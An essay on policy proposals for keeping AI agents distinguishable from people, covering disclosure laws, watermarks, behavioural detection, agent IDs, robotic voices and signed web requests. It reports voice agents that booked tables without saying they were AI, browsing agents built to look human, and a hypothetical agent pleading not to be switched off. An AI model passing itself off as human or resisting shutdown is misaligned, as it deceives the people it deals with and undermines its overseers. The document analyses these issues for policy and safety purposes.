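# Should advanced AI agents be required to remain detectably non-human?

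## What it means for an agent to be detectably non-human

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world, for example by browsing, buying, writing or phoning. Agents use the same telephone lines, web forms and comment boxes as people, so whoever is at the other end may mistake one for a person. Some lawmakers and researchers want to prevent that. A detectability mandate is any legal duty meant to keep agents distinguishable from people. California's bot law and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act are early examples. Supporters of such mandates disagree about what an agent should have to do, partly because "detectable" can mean several things.

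Researchers also define "agent" slightly differently. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, and gives phone calls and online purchases as examples. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent also deals with third parties such as a flight-booking site. It can also work from vague instructions, while ordinary software needs exact ones.

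*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition closer to a test, because it was selecting products for a catalogue. A product had to do most of a task without continuous input from its user. It had to pursue a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant using outside tools at least three times on its own. It also needed write access to a computer, so that it could make changes as well as produce text, and it had to handle new and loosely specified tasks. Thirty products qualified by the end of 2025. *Regulating AI Agents*, by the legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), emphasizes limited human oversight, with an agent planning and adapting through a long sequence of actions while a person checks only occasionally. All of these definitions exclude a chatbot that only recommends a restaurant.

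### How the question became practical

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Around 2000, websites began to deter automated sign-ups with CAPTCHAs, automatic tests meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. CAPTCHAs are partly named after the Turing test, but their judge is a computer. On 8 May 2018, Google announced Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, explained how the company had made it sound natural. Its engineers added "hmm"s and "uh"s, matched the speed at which people expect a reply, and sometimes slowed the system down because a pause before answering a complicated sentence felt more natural. On whether to tell the person answering,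 they wrote only that transparency mattered and that Google would experiment with the right approach. Fortune (2019) reported that the caller in the launch recordings did not identify itself to the people who answered, and that after the event raised questions about privacy, Google promised an announcement at the start of each call. Duplex was hardly an agent by the standard of Staufer and colleagues, since it could handle only the few kinds of call Google had trained it for, but it showed that a machine could pass for a person on an ordinary phone call.

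Earlier systems needed no rule because listeners could recognise a computerised voice within a sentence. Leviathan and Matias complained that such voices were stilted and struggled with simple words. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, says this cue has largely gone. It adds that the setting no longer helps people recognise AI either. People once met AI on websites or devices plainly built for it, but developers now connect voice systems to ordinary phone lines, where callers may expect a human and there is no screen to display a label.

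*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) points out that browsing agents run real browsers, some of them on the user's own computer and home connection, so neither the network address nor the browser's name sets them apart from human users. Six of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued explicitly use a browser name like Chrome's and a local or residential connection. The maker of one product, Browser Use, advertises that it browses "like a human". For 21 of the thirty, the catalogue records no documented default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The catalogue is based on public documents rather than product tests, so a few of the 21 may tell people without documenting it.

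In late 2026, British restaurants were having trouble with automated reservation requests as Meta launched its assistant Muse in the country (Business Quarter, *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations*, 2026). Practice varies by product. Google's caller says it is an automated system phoning for a customer (Retail Insider, *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant*, 2026). Duplex is now part of Google's Gemini assistant, where it can accept a later table but cannot pay a deposit over the phone (GeekRadar, *Gemini can take a later table*, 2026).

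The Chinese newspaper Yangtse Evening Post tried two other calling assistants for *AI替人打电话订座成为现实，到底靠不靠谱* (2026), and neither announced that it was an AI. One spoke fluently with a hotpot chain, its tone and pauses close to a person's, and the assistant's customer service confirmed that it had no built-in notice. A user of another product, which does announce itself, told the newspaper that a restaurant hung up on hearing the word "AI". That is one anecdote, but it suggests why a developer might prefer to leave out the announcement.

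### Four kinds of signal

Suppose a woman asks an agent to arrange an evening out. The agent phones a restaurant to book a table, buys a concert ticket on a website and, the next day, posts a review of the meal based on a few of her remarks. She is the agent's *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts. Under EU law, the company that puts the agent on the market is its *provider*. A *deployer* is an organization that uses an AI system professionally, such as a concierge firm that sends agents to make bookings for clients. The woman is not a deployer, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes personal, non-professional use.

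**Disclosure** means telling a person, in words or with a plain label, that they are dealing with an AI. It can be an opening sentence on a phone call or a tag beside an online review. The person needs no equipment to understand it. Gausen and colleagues assign responsibility for interface labels to deployers and platforms, and for statements in the model's own words mainly to the developer that trained it. Both forms fail if the people behind the agent do not cooperate.

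Disclosure may also come only on request. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) retells the account of Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, who took a booking call from what sounded like a very realistic human being. The voice confirmed that it was "an AI booking process" only after Strauss found something slightly off and asked whether it was a bot.

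A **machine-readable mark** is a signal that software can read and people usually cannot perceive. It can be embedded in the text, sound or image itself, in which case it is called a *watermark*, or attached to the output as metadata. The provider has to add the mark when the system generates the output. A platform or regulator with the right detector can then look for it without the agent's help, though the check will fail if someone has removed the mark. Ordinary readers benefit only if the platform runs the check and displays the result, or if they know about a detector and can interpret its results. For this reason, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not accept an imperceptible mark on its own as a way to inform someone in a conversation.

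Few agents carry such marks. Staufer and colleagues found support for watermarking generated media in only three of the thirty agents they examined. A watermark also has to be embedded in media, and an agent buying a ticket produces only clicks and form entries. The agent's web requests can still include a line of text naming the browser or program that sent them. That name is also a machine-readable mark, but a weak one, because any other program can copy it.

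A **behavioural tell** is a feature of how an agent acts, types, moves or speaks that reveals it is not human. For example, when the restaurant's employee offered to hold a table, one of the assistants in the Chinese test ignored the offer and repeated its question about whether diners queue or take a number. That tell was accidental. A provider can also build one in, such as a deliberately robotic voice, but that depends on the provider's cooperation, as a spoken notice does. An accidental tell needs no cooperation, so it is the only one of the four signals that can expose an agent whose operator wants to hide it, though the observer has to spot it.

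On a website, that work means recording how visitors behave. Wang and colleagues built a dummy site for booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum, and compared seven agents with 56 students. Some agents pasted text where most people would type, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement together distinguished all seven agents from the students. A commercial bot detector from Cloudflare, a large web-infrastructure company, caught one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future agents may behave more like people. People paste text too, so a site that relies on such signs risks *false positives*, or people wrongly classed as AI.

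An **agent identifier** is a checkable credential that shows which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching it to a single running instance, such as one chat session, because two copies of the same product may be working for different people. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted when an agent makes financial transactions or contacts real people, both of which are involved in arranging an evening out. The provider would normally issue the credential, and the website, bank or phone company would check it.

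The credential does not have to reveal the principal's name to everyone. In their paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues compare this to car licence plates and the registries behind them, and suggest that access to the name might be limited to authorised parties. This signal also depends on cooperation, since an agent can visit a site without a credential, although the site can then refuse it access.

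A site can verify a credential, unlike a bare name. Seven of the thirty agents in the catalogue had a published name and published network addresses that sites could check, and one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested 10,000 popular sites and found that about one in five refused a visitor that used an AI agent's name but served the same visitor when it used a browser's name. An agent whose network address sites could verify reached 77% of the pages that had refused the unverified copy.

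### Which signal reaches whom

The table follows the evening out and shows what each kind of signal could offer at each step, if the parties responsible provided it.

| Step | Disclosure | Machine-readable mark | Behavioural tell | Agent identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoning the restaurant | The host hears that the caller is an AI | A watermark in the audio, which the host cannot hear | Odd timing or phrasing that the host may notice | A tag on the call naming who controls the agent |
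| Buying the ticket | Nobody is present to hear or read it | A name in the web request, easy to copy | Typing, scrolling and mouse movement, if the site records them | A signature that the site can verify |
| Posting the review | A label that readers see | A watermark in the text that the platform can look for | Pasting, visible to the platform; style, visible to readers | A credential that the platform can check and store |

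If an AI agent phones a restaurant and says in its first sentence that it is an AI, the host can hang up or carry on. A ticket site that the agent also uses gets no such notice, because only the host heard the call. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the general point that the company running an agent generally has access to all of its outputs, while an outside service knows only those that concern its own service. The call doesn't help the restaurant later, either. If the agent writes a review and the owner reads it the next day, nothing in the call shows that the same agent wrote it.

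The ticket site has to rely on its own evidence. Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into the visitor's declared name and accompanying headers, its network address, the technical fingerprint of its connection and browser, and its behaviour over time. A declared name and an address that the provider has published can together serve as an identifier. The fingerprint and behaviour are useful mainly when the agent presents no identifier. A law that requires agents to inform people may not apply to this step, and the European Commission excludes exchanges purely between machines from the Article 50 duty to inform.

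The platform may be able to detect a watermark in the review, but its readers will not know about it unless the platform tells them. Under the AI Act, a platform that only hosts other people's content is not itself required to label it, though the European Commission encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels.

A regulator sees none of this as it happens. If the ticket turns out to be one of hundreds bought for resale, or the review is false, an investigator would want to connect the call, the purchase and the review to one agent and one principal. A spoken notice would help only if somebody had recorded it. An identifier present at all three steps would connect them, and the provider's own logs might too. One of the assistants in the Chinese test already has a partial identifier, since it always calls from numbers beginning with 950. Staff who know the prefix could guess that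 they are talking to that product, but they can't tell from the number who sent the assistant.

"Detectable" may therefore mean detectable by an unaided person, by software, or only after an investigation. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. A caller with a flawless human voice, a signed credential and complete logs would be easy to trace but very hard for the host to recognise. If a caller announces itself but leaves no identifier or log, the host would know it is an agent, but an investigator would find it very hard to trace. People who object mainly to deception want the host to know during the call. People concerned with accountability can often accept a software check or a trail for investigators. Opponents of a general mandate doubt that the law should demand any of the three from every agent.

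## The case for agents that people can recognise as machines

Calls for recognisable machines are older than today's agents. In September 2010 two British research councils brought together roboticists, lawyers, artists and social scientists, who drafted five rules for the people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints the rules with the group's commentary. One rule forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and adds that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The group found this rule the hardest to word and settled on a mild version, under which a robot may give the impression of real intelligence so long as anyone who deals with it has some way to "lift the curtain" and find out what it is.

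In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposes a law that would require designers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else. Each system would also have to identify itself at the start of any interaction. Walsh modelled this "Turing Red Flag law" on Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person carrying a red flag to walk in front of any motor vehicle. He concedes that the act restricted motoring more than safety required and that the railways profited from it, but he still thinks the public had a right to a warning while the technology was new. He accepts that society might repeal his own law once AI systems become normal.

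Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed only a disclosure rule, that an AI system "must clearly disclose that it is not human", in a New York Times article reprinted in The Community Voice as *How to regulate artificial intelligence* (2017). The law professor Frank Pasquale was more interested in how AI is designed. He writes in *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, that AI "should not counterfeit humanity". In 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett called for a ban on making or passing along "counterfeit people", in an essay that Daily Nous excerpted in *Dennett on AI*.

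Advocates of recognisable agents propose two different duties. A duty to tell requires an agent to say what it is, but allows it to sound as human as its maker likes. A duty to seem artificial also requires the maker to give it a voice, manner or appearance that people will not take for human. Etzioni wants the duty to tell, Pasquale leans towards the duty to seem artificial, and Walsh wants both. Their reasons do not all support the same duty.

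### A right not to be deceived

Etzioni cites Jill Watson, a bot that worked as a teaching assistant on an online course at Georgia Tech in 2016 and fooled students into thinking it was human. He objects that they did not know what was answering them, though he does not say that any of them got bad answers. One sentence at the start of the course, saying that Jill Watson was a bot, would have solved the problem.

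In an interview that Brooklyn Law School published as *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (2021), Pasquale said that several research programmes essentially set out to make people believe a machine has emotions and sensations. He calls this "fundamentally dishonest" because he thinks feelings such as anger and sympathy depend on having a body. He thinks that if an AI has any experience at all, it is very different from ours.

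Having an agent announce that it is an AI does not fully answer Pasquale's complaint. Suppose an agent phones a widow about her husband's bank account, says that it is an AI, then adds with a catch in its voice that it is heartbroken for her. She knows an AI is calling, but the call is still misleading because of the claim of heartbreak and the catch in the voice. Pasquale's argument therefore supports a rule against faking feelings, which is narrower than a rule that agents must sound like machines.

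Walsh worries that an announcement may not work for some people. His five-year-old daughter had a doll that answered questions through Apple's Siri, and he was not sure she understood that the answers came from a smartphone. He also mentions people with dementia, who might mistake an AI system for a human. Someone who cannot remember the start of a call needs a cue that lasts throughout. This is a good argument for making some agents seem artificial, but it applies only to vulnerable users, the group that the 2010 rule singled out.

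Some roboticists object that care robots need deception, because a robot can ease a patient's loneliness only if it seems to be company. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, replies that experiments could settle this and that the objection is probably wrong, since people already become attached to fictional characters and to objects that plainly do not think. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026), however, allows that a robot teacher or therapeutic companion might need some implicit deception after the user has given informed consent. It makes no such allowance for a scheduling assistant, which can be just as useful when it is openly a machine. Most agents that phone restaurants are more like scheduling assistants than teachers or companions.

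Walsh also argues that people have a practical reason to know when they are dealing with a machine, because machines behave differently from people. A driver who knows that the car approaching a red light is autonomous can assume it will stop. A poker player would like to know that an opponent never tires and computes the odds very accurately. Walsh applies the same reasoning to dealings between machines. If you send a bot to buy a car, your bot should be told whether it is negotiating with a person or with the dealer's bot. A duty to disclose is enough in all these cases. An autonomous car could carry the distinctive plates or flashing magenta light that Walsh suggests, and would not need to drive in a recognisably robotic way.

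### Protection from manipulation

The 2010 group gave the example of a robot toy. Once its owner is attached to it, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires, and charge the family to meet them. Bryson recalls that the academics were strikingly unanimous that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma, which companies and governments could use to manipulate people. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the mechanism in more detail. A designer copies signals that people associate with persons, such as an apparent need to "rest". Users start to feel obligations towards the system, and whoever controls it can exploit those feelings.

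Dennett gave a reason to doubt that knowing they are talking to a machine is enough to protect people. His term "intentional stance" means predicting and explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. When something talks sensibly to us, he wrote, this stance is "easy to invoke and almost impossible to resist, even for experts". Walsh recalls an early example from the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that parodied a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary asked for privacy so that she could talk to it, though she presumably knew it was his program.

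If humanlike agents influence people even when people know they are machines, the safest course is to build agents that don't seem human. The risk of manipulation is therefore a stronger argument than the risk of deception for requiring agents to seem artificial. How much stronger depends on whether labelling an agent as AI weakens its influence, which experiments can measure.

A mechanical manner would remove only one means of manipulation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a design code for social chatbots, starts with the principle that they should be upfront and consistent about being non-human. It has separate rules against tactics that manufacture intimacy, such as flattery, and against designs that mainly prolong use. An agent with a flat metallic voice can still flatter customers or keep them on the line.

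Scale adds to the case for requiring agents to disclose that they are machines. One operator can run thousands of agents at once, while a human fraudster has to sit through each conversation. Etzioni (2018), in *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni*, told a committee of the US Congress that bots had posed as people during the most recent election. If five hundred comments on a proposed law carry an AI label, readers can suspect a campaign and discount them. Requiring the agents to write in a stilted style as well would add little. However, the operators most eager to sway an election are also the least likely to comply with either requirement.

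### Trust between people

Bots that pass as human can harm even people who never meet one, as Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money suggests. A forged banknote cheats the person who accepts it and gives everyone else a reason to doubt genuine notes. Similarly, if any caller might be a machine, a real daughter phoning from a strange number has to prove who she is. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) repeats the comparison and adds that people may spend more and more time with simulated company, as they did with social media. A label would not prevent that, because people can prefer an AI companion even when they know it is a machine.

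Harm from AIs that pass as human is hard to bring before a court. *Unsettled Law* (2024) points out that such "counterfeit people" could slowly hinder a society without causing any single concrete injury, and asks whether tort law, which compensates people for wrongs done to them, should recognise such a claim. It also raises the alternative of requiring every AI to identify itself conspicuously, with regular reminders, under threat of severe penalties.

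Dennett wanted AI output to carry a watermark, much like the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that helps protect them from copying. Phones and computers would display a warning when they detected the watermark, and anyone who disabled it would face "horrific penalties". For the user, this amounts to a duty to disclose that the output is from an AI, since the device gives the warning and the voice can still sound as human as before.

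In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) doubts the history behind the comparison. He argues that counterfeiting mainly hurt the sovereign, by weakening control over the currency in which the state collected taxes and paid its debts. Forged money sometimes helped trade when coins were scarce, and Parliaments later abolished the death penalty for counterfeiting. Schliesser does want laws against the risk that Dennett describes, but he warns that fear of deception could lead governments to overreact by building a surveillance society. I think this history weakens the case for horrific penalties more than it weakens the point about trust, since a shopkeeper who cannot tell good notes from bad has a problem even if the sovereign is the main victim.

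Another objection comes from Dennett's own philosophy. He had long held that if treating a system as having beliefs helps us predict its behaviour, then it has beliefs in the only sense that matters. Some readers at Daily Nous asked how a sophisticated bot could then be counterfeit. Others answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. Schliesser also separates the two, arguing that personhood is a moral or legal status that a system does not gain just because we can predict its behaviour this way.

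Compliance is the harder problem. Suppose 50 of 100 phone calls come from agents, and 45 of those agents announce themselves. That leaves 55 unannounced calls, 50 from humans and 5 from agents. A person who hears no announcement can then be about 91% confident that the caller is human, up from 50% before the call. This gives people more reason to trust unannounced callers, but the five silent agents probably include those whose operators have the most to hide.

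### Keeping someone responsible

The 2010 group insisted that a robot is a tool and that a human is always to blame for what it does. Under the group's fifth rule, people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. The group preferred the model used for British cars, which have a registered keeper, to the one used for cats and dogs, which did not need a registered owner. Bryson wants a robot that has crashed into your house to be as easy to trace as a car.

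Etzioni proposes a similar rule, that "My A.I. did it" should not excuse illegal behaviour. In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, published in Communications of the ACM, he holds the owner, operator or builder at fault, depending on the case. Pasquale would require every system to indicate its creator, controller and owner.

This reason gives little support to either duty, since it supports requiring an agent identifier, or at least a name. Recognition may help a little, since a host who knows the caller is a machine knows to ask whose it is. Bryson adds that people who identify too closely with a robot may blame the robot itself, which would benefit its manufacturer.

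Someone also has to enforce such rules. In his review *Humanizing Automation* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman admired the principles in Pasquale's book but asked which government agencies would impose them, and with what deadlines and penalties.

### A robotic voice for every talking AI

Pasquale argues that little would be lost by requiring agents to seem artificial, because hospitals, schools and police stations have little to gain from putting software into humanoid bodies. Shneiderman agreed on design grounds, comparing humanoid robots to aeroplanes that flap their wings. But these arguments concern bodies, and they apply poorly to telephone calls, where a stilted voice can be hard to understand.

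In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose that all talking AIs and robots pass their voices through a ring modulator, the effect used for the Daleks' voices in the television series *Doctor Who*. The machines would still speak fluently.

A ring modulator multiplies one signal by another, in this case a voice by a steady low tone called the carrier. Multiplying two pure tones produces two new ones, at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. If part of a voice vibrates at 250 hertz (250 times a second), a 30-hertz carrier turns it into a pair of tones at 220 and 280 hertz. The parts of a sung or spoken vowel normally sit at whole-number multiples of one base frequency, such as 125, 250 and 375 hertz, which is why we hear them as a single pitch. The new tones do not fit that series, so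 the voice sounds rough and metallic.

Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard carrier frequency somewhere between 30 and 80 hertz, and a strength of at least 20 percent. At partial strength, much of the original voice remains. A common way to write this is

*y(t) = x(t) × [1 + m × sin(2πft)]*

where *x* is the original voice, *y* is the result, *f* is the carrier frequency and *m* is the strength. With *f* at 30 hertz and *m* at 0.2, the size of the voice signal swings between 80% and 120% of its normal level thirty times a second. Each new tone is a tenth as strong as the part of the voice that produced it. The words and their timing stay the same, and Schneier and Raghavan say that the speech remains intelligible.

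They demonstrated the effect on an AI-generated podcast about their article, using a 30-hertz carrier at 25% and 40%. An AI model wrote the 50 lines of code. They expect the industry to test other settings and settle on a good balance.

Schneier and Raghavan argue that it isn't enough for an agent to say that it is an AI, because AI speech will come in too many forms for a label. They want a signal that works on a single second of audio, in any language and culture, without limiting what the system can say. A spoken notice doesn't meet the first requirement, because anyone who joins the call later will miss it. If an agent phones a restaurant and the waiter hands the call to the manager, she won't have heard the notice, but she would still hear a modulated voice.

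One objection is that criminals will leave the modulator out. A reader of Schneier's blog compared the idea to the "evil bit", an old internet joke in which malicious traffic labels itself. Schneier and Raghavan accept that scammers will not comply, and say the same is true of any security standard, but they argue that most uses will run through the popular voice services of major companies. If so, a regulator could deal with a few providers instead of every business that uses an agent. A concierge firm that would prefer to skip the announcement could not easily remove an effect that its voice supplier had built in. This is plausible for ordinary commerce, but they give no figures for how much AI speech passes through such services.

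Another reader argued that the proposal would leave people more vulnerable to criminals. If honest AIs all sound robotic, listeners may come to treat a natural voice as proof that the speaker is human, and a scammer with a cloned voice will benefit. Spoken labels carry the same risk, but it may be greater with the modulator, because people are meant to learn to rely on its sound without thinking.

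It is also unclear whether people would recognise the sound. Schneier and Raghavan say it is universally heard as robotic because film and television have used it for so long. Several readers commented that the samples reminded them of a bad connection or over-compressed audio. Others found them unpleasant, and one with imperfect hearing could barely follow the stronger version. These are only a handful of blog comments, but the essay reports no listening test. If people on a phone call mistook the sound for a bad line, it would fail to identify the agent as a machine.

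### AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, applies the design argument to what an AI says about itself. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that AIs have no feelings or consciousness and that developers "must not train them to act as though they do". He mainly criticises the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, in which the company says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. Suleyman fears that an AI trained on this idea would act as if it were entitled to freedoms and rights, and that people might be unable to control it.

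Suleyman would not be satisfied with an agent that announces it is an AI at the start of every call and uses a ring modulator to sound robotic, because it could still beg its user not to switch it off. His rule requires agents to seem artificial in what they claim about their inner lives. The rule would barely restrict an agent that books tables, since the job gives it no reason to discuss its feelings.

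The argument is weaker for anyone less certain than Suleyman that AIs lack consciousness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's proposal that AI systems should elicit emotional responses that fit their actual moral standing. If a system feels nothing, Schwitzgebel's and Suleyman's proposals lead to similar designs. When a system's moral standing is uncertain, the review still advises designers to avoid interfaces that encourage users to infer consciousness from humanlike behaviour and self-reports. This advice does not require the system to deny having feelings, and a confident denial could be false.

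*Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Suleyman has since said he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness. His rule could make such evidence harder to find. If developers train every system not to act as though it were conscious, researchers will learn very little from its behaviour and its statements about itself about whether it is conscious.

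## The case for verified identity instead of a recognisable manner

Some researchers and engineers think it matters more to know who sent an AI agent than to notice that it is an AI. A restaurant host who hears a metallic voice knows that a machine is calling, but not whose machine it is or whether anyone will turn up for the booking. On this view, an agent may talk, type and browse as much like a human as its maker likes, provided that the people and websites it deals with can check its identity.

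Few of them put it so strongly. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues treat identifiers as an addition to notices such as those in the EU's AI Act. They point out that someone told "this is an AI" still doesn't know which AI it is, and it might, for instance, be a product that attackers can easily hijack.

Unlike a recognisable manner, identity checks don't depend on agents being bad at imitating people. A site that spots agents by their typing will miss those that learn to type like people, but an agent's typing doesn't affect the result of a cryptographic check. Identity checks also work where nobody is present to hear a robotic voice, such as on a ticket site.

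Verified identity is mainly an answer to fraud and unaccountable agents. It does much less for the people Pasquale and Dennett worried about, because it is only a weak answer to manipulation. A widow who hears an agent speak in a heartbroken voice on the phone is just as misled even if her bank can look up the agent's provider.

### What an identifier would contain

Chan and colleagues divide an ID into an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any facts attached to it. In the basic version they sketch, the attributes are a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of past incidents, and links to any agents that created the system or were created by it. If one agent launches fifty more to make phone calls, an investigator who finds one of the fifty can follow these links back to the original.

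*AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype that gives each AI system contributing to scientific research a permanent number and a public profile. The profile lists the system's name, type, model and version, and linked human operator. A proposal for "authenticated delegation", described below, adds the agent's permissions. No single proposal has every field, but together they suggest what the ticket site in the example of the evening out could learn from an identifier.

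| Part of the identifier | What the ticket site would read | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Product, version and a number for this session | The provider |
| Provider | The company that runs the agent | The web domain where the company publishes its keys |
| Principal | A pseudonym for the woman who wants the ticket | The service she logs in with |
| Permissions | Two tickets, at most £120, today only | The woman, through the same service |
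| Contact | Where to report a fault | The provider |

The principal is the most sensitive entry. Chan and colleagues would include information identifying the user only where the stakes are high, for example when a company's agent operates critical infrastructure. Even without a name, times and activities can reveal who someone is, and companies could follow an identifier from site to site as they now do with cookies. An advertiser that recognised a long-running personal assistant could then try to influence what it buys for its owner. Their later paper on infrastructure still lists two open questions about IDs: when they should link to the user, and who should be allowed to contact an agent through them.

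A genuine identifier can also link to outdated information. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card since the first release. A site that checked the ID of a newer version would have received a link to the original system card.

For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, and they would still let agents without IDs use services. A bank might require an ID for a large transfer, and a telephone company might require one before letting an agent make calls. Other sites could slow down visitors without an ID instead of refusing them. They compare this to the spread of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. No central authority enforced it, but browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked it, and it became the norm. Chan and colleagues are therefore proposing much less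 than a general mandate, although GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* argues that EU law probably already requires verifiable labels on agents' web requests.

### Proof that someone sent the agent

The ticket site can know which company runs an agent without knowing whether the woman agreed to the purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes that a website be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted the particular action.

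The user would create a digital authorisation, the agent would present it, and the site would check it. South and colleagues say this need not differ much from how people already let a calendar app read their calendar. They want more care with agents because an agent can do many things its user did not foresee. If the woman authorises two tickets for up to £120 and a malfunctioning agent orders twenty, the site can refuse the order because it exceeds her permission.

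Payment companies have started to build systems of this kind. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's consent in signed "mandates" tied to the contents of the transaction, so a mandate for two tickets does not match an order for twenty. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, and OpenAI and the payment firm Stripe have a standard for checkout by agents. *Provable Authority* presents a protocol to stop agents that share an allowance from overspending it. Two agents could each check that £120 remains and then both spend it, so the protocol sets the money aside before issuing a single-use credential for the purchase.

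Delegation is the part of the identity proposals that most directly replaces a recognisable manner, at least in commerce. A shop that can check who will pay, how much and for what has little reason to care whether a person or a program filled in the form. But the shop would still have to trust the service that issued the authorisation, and a person can authorise an agent to do harm.

### How an agent signs a web request

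Most of the practical work concerns the narrower question of how a website can tell that a request really comes from the operator it names. A name alone is easy to copy. Sites can check network addresses instead, but Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google point out that dedicated addresses are expensive and that operators often rent them from cloud companies, which makes ownership hard to determine. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) uses signatures to address this. It is a draft for the Web Bot Auth group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

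The method relies on a pair of matching keys. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check one.

1. The operator creates the two keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file, normally at a fixed address on its own website.
2. Before the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to sign a short text. This includes the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the operator's website, a fingerprint of the key, and the times when the signature was made and when it expires.
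3. The agent sends the request along with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the operator's address.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it already holds, and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the signed text or used a different private key.
5. The site decides how to treat that operator. It can serve the page, limit the number of requests, or refuse.

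In *terms.txt*, Chowdhury (2026) proposes that a site state its terms in advance by publishing a file that lists what it allows for each purpose and each part of the site. In Chowdhury's example, agents may read ordinary articles free but must pay one US cent per request for premium pages, and companies collecting training data may not access the premium pages. An agent sends a signed statement of its purpose with its request. If the agent owes money, the site replies with the price. The agent can also carry a token showing that it acts for a subscriber, under a pseudonym that differs from site to site, so the site learns that a subscriber sent the agent but not which one.

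A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The basic signature also leaves out the body of the request, where a web form usually puts the details of an order. An agent buying tickets would have to add a digest, a short code computed from the order, and sign that too. Otherwise someone could change two tickets to twenty and the signature would still be valid.

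### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain web address signed certain parts of the request. Meunier and Major acknowledge that it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised what it is doing. A swindler can register a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If sites block that domain, the swindler can register another, and the protocol is not designed to prevent this. Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

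A signature is still useful because it lets a ticket site give more freedom to an operator whose agents have behaved well for a year, and treat a domain that appeared yesterday with caution. But the trust comes from the record of past visits, and the signature only ensures that the site is looking at the right record. Signed statements of purpose have the same limit. Chowdhury points out that a signature shows who made the statement, not that it is true. If a company says it wants an article for a search index and then trains a model on the article, the signed statement is evidence against the company afterwards.

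A signature does not prove that the visitor is an AI agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, much as a bot can use a person's password.

Most web requests carry no signature, including those from people's browsers, and Meunier and Major write that a site receiving an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". The sender could be a person, a harmless old program or an agent in disguise. Signatures let a site recognise agents whose operators choose to identify them, but not distinguish unsigned agents from people. A law requiring every agent to sign would have the same weakness as one requiring spoken announcements, since operators with something to hide would ignore it.

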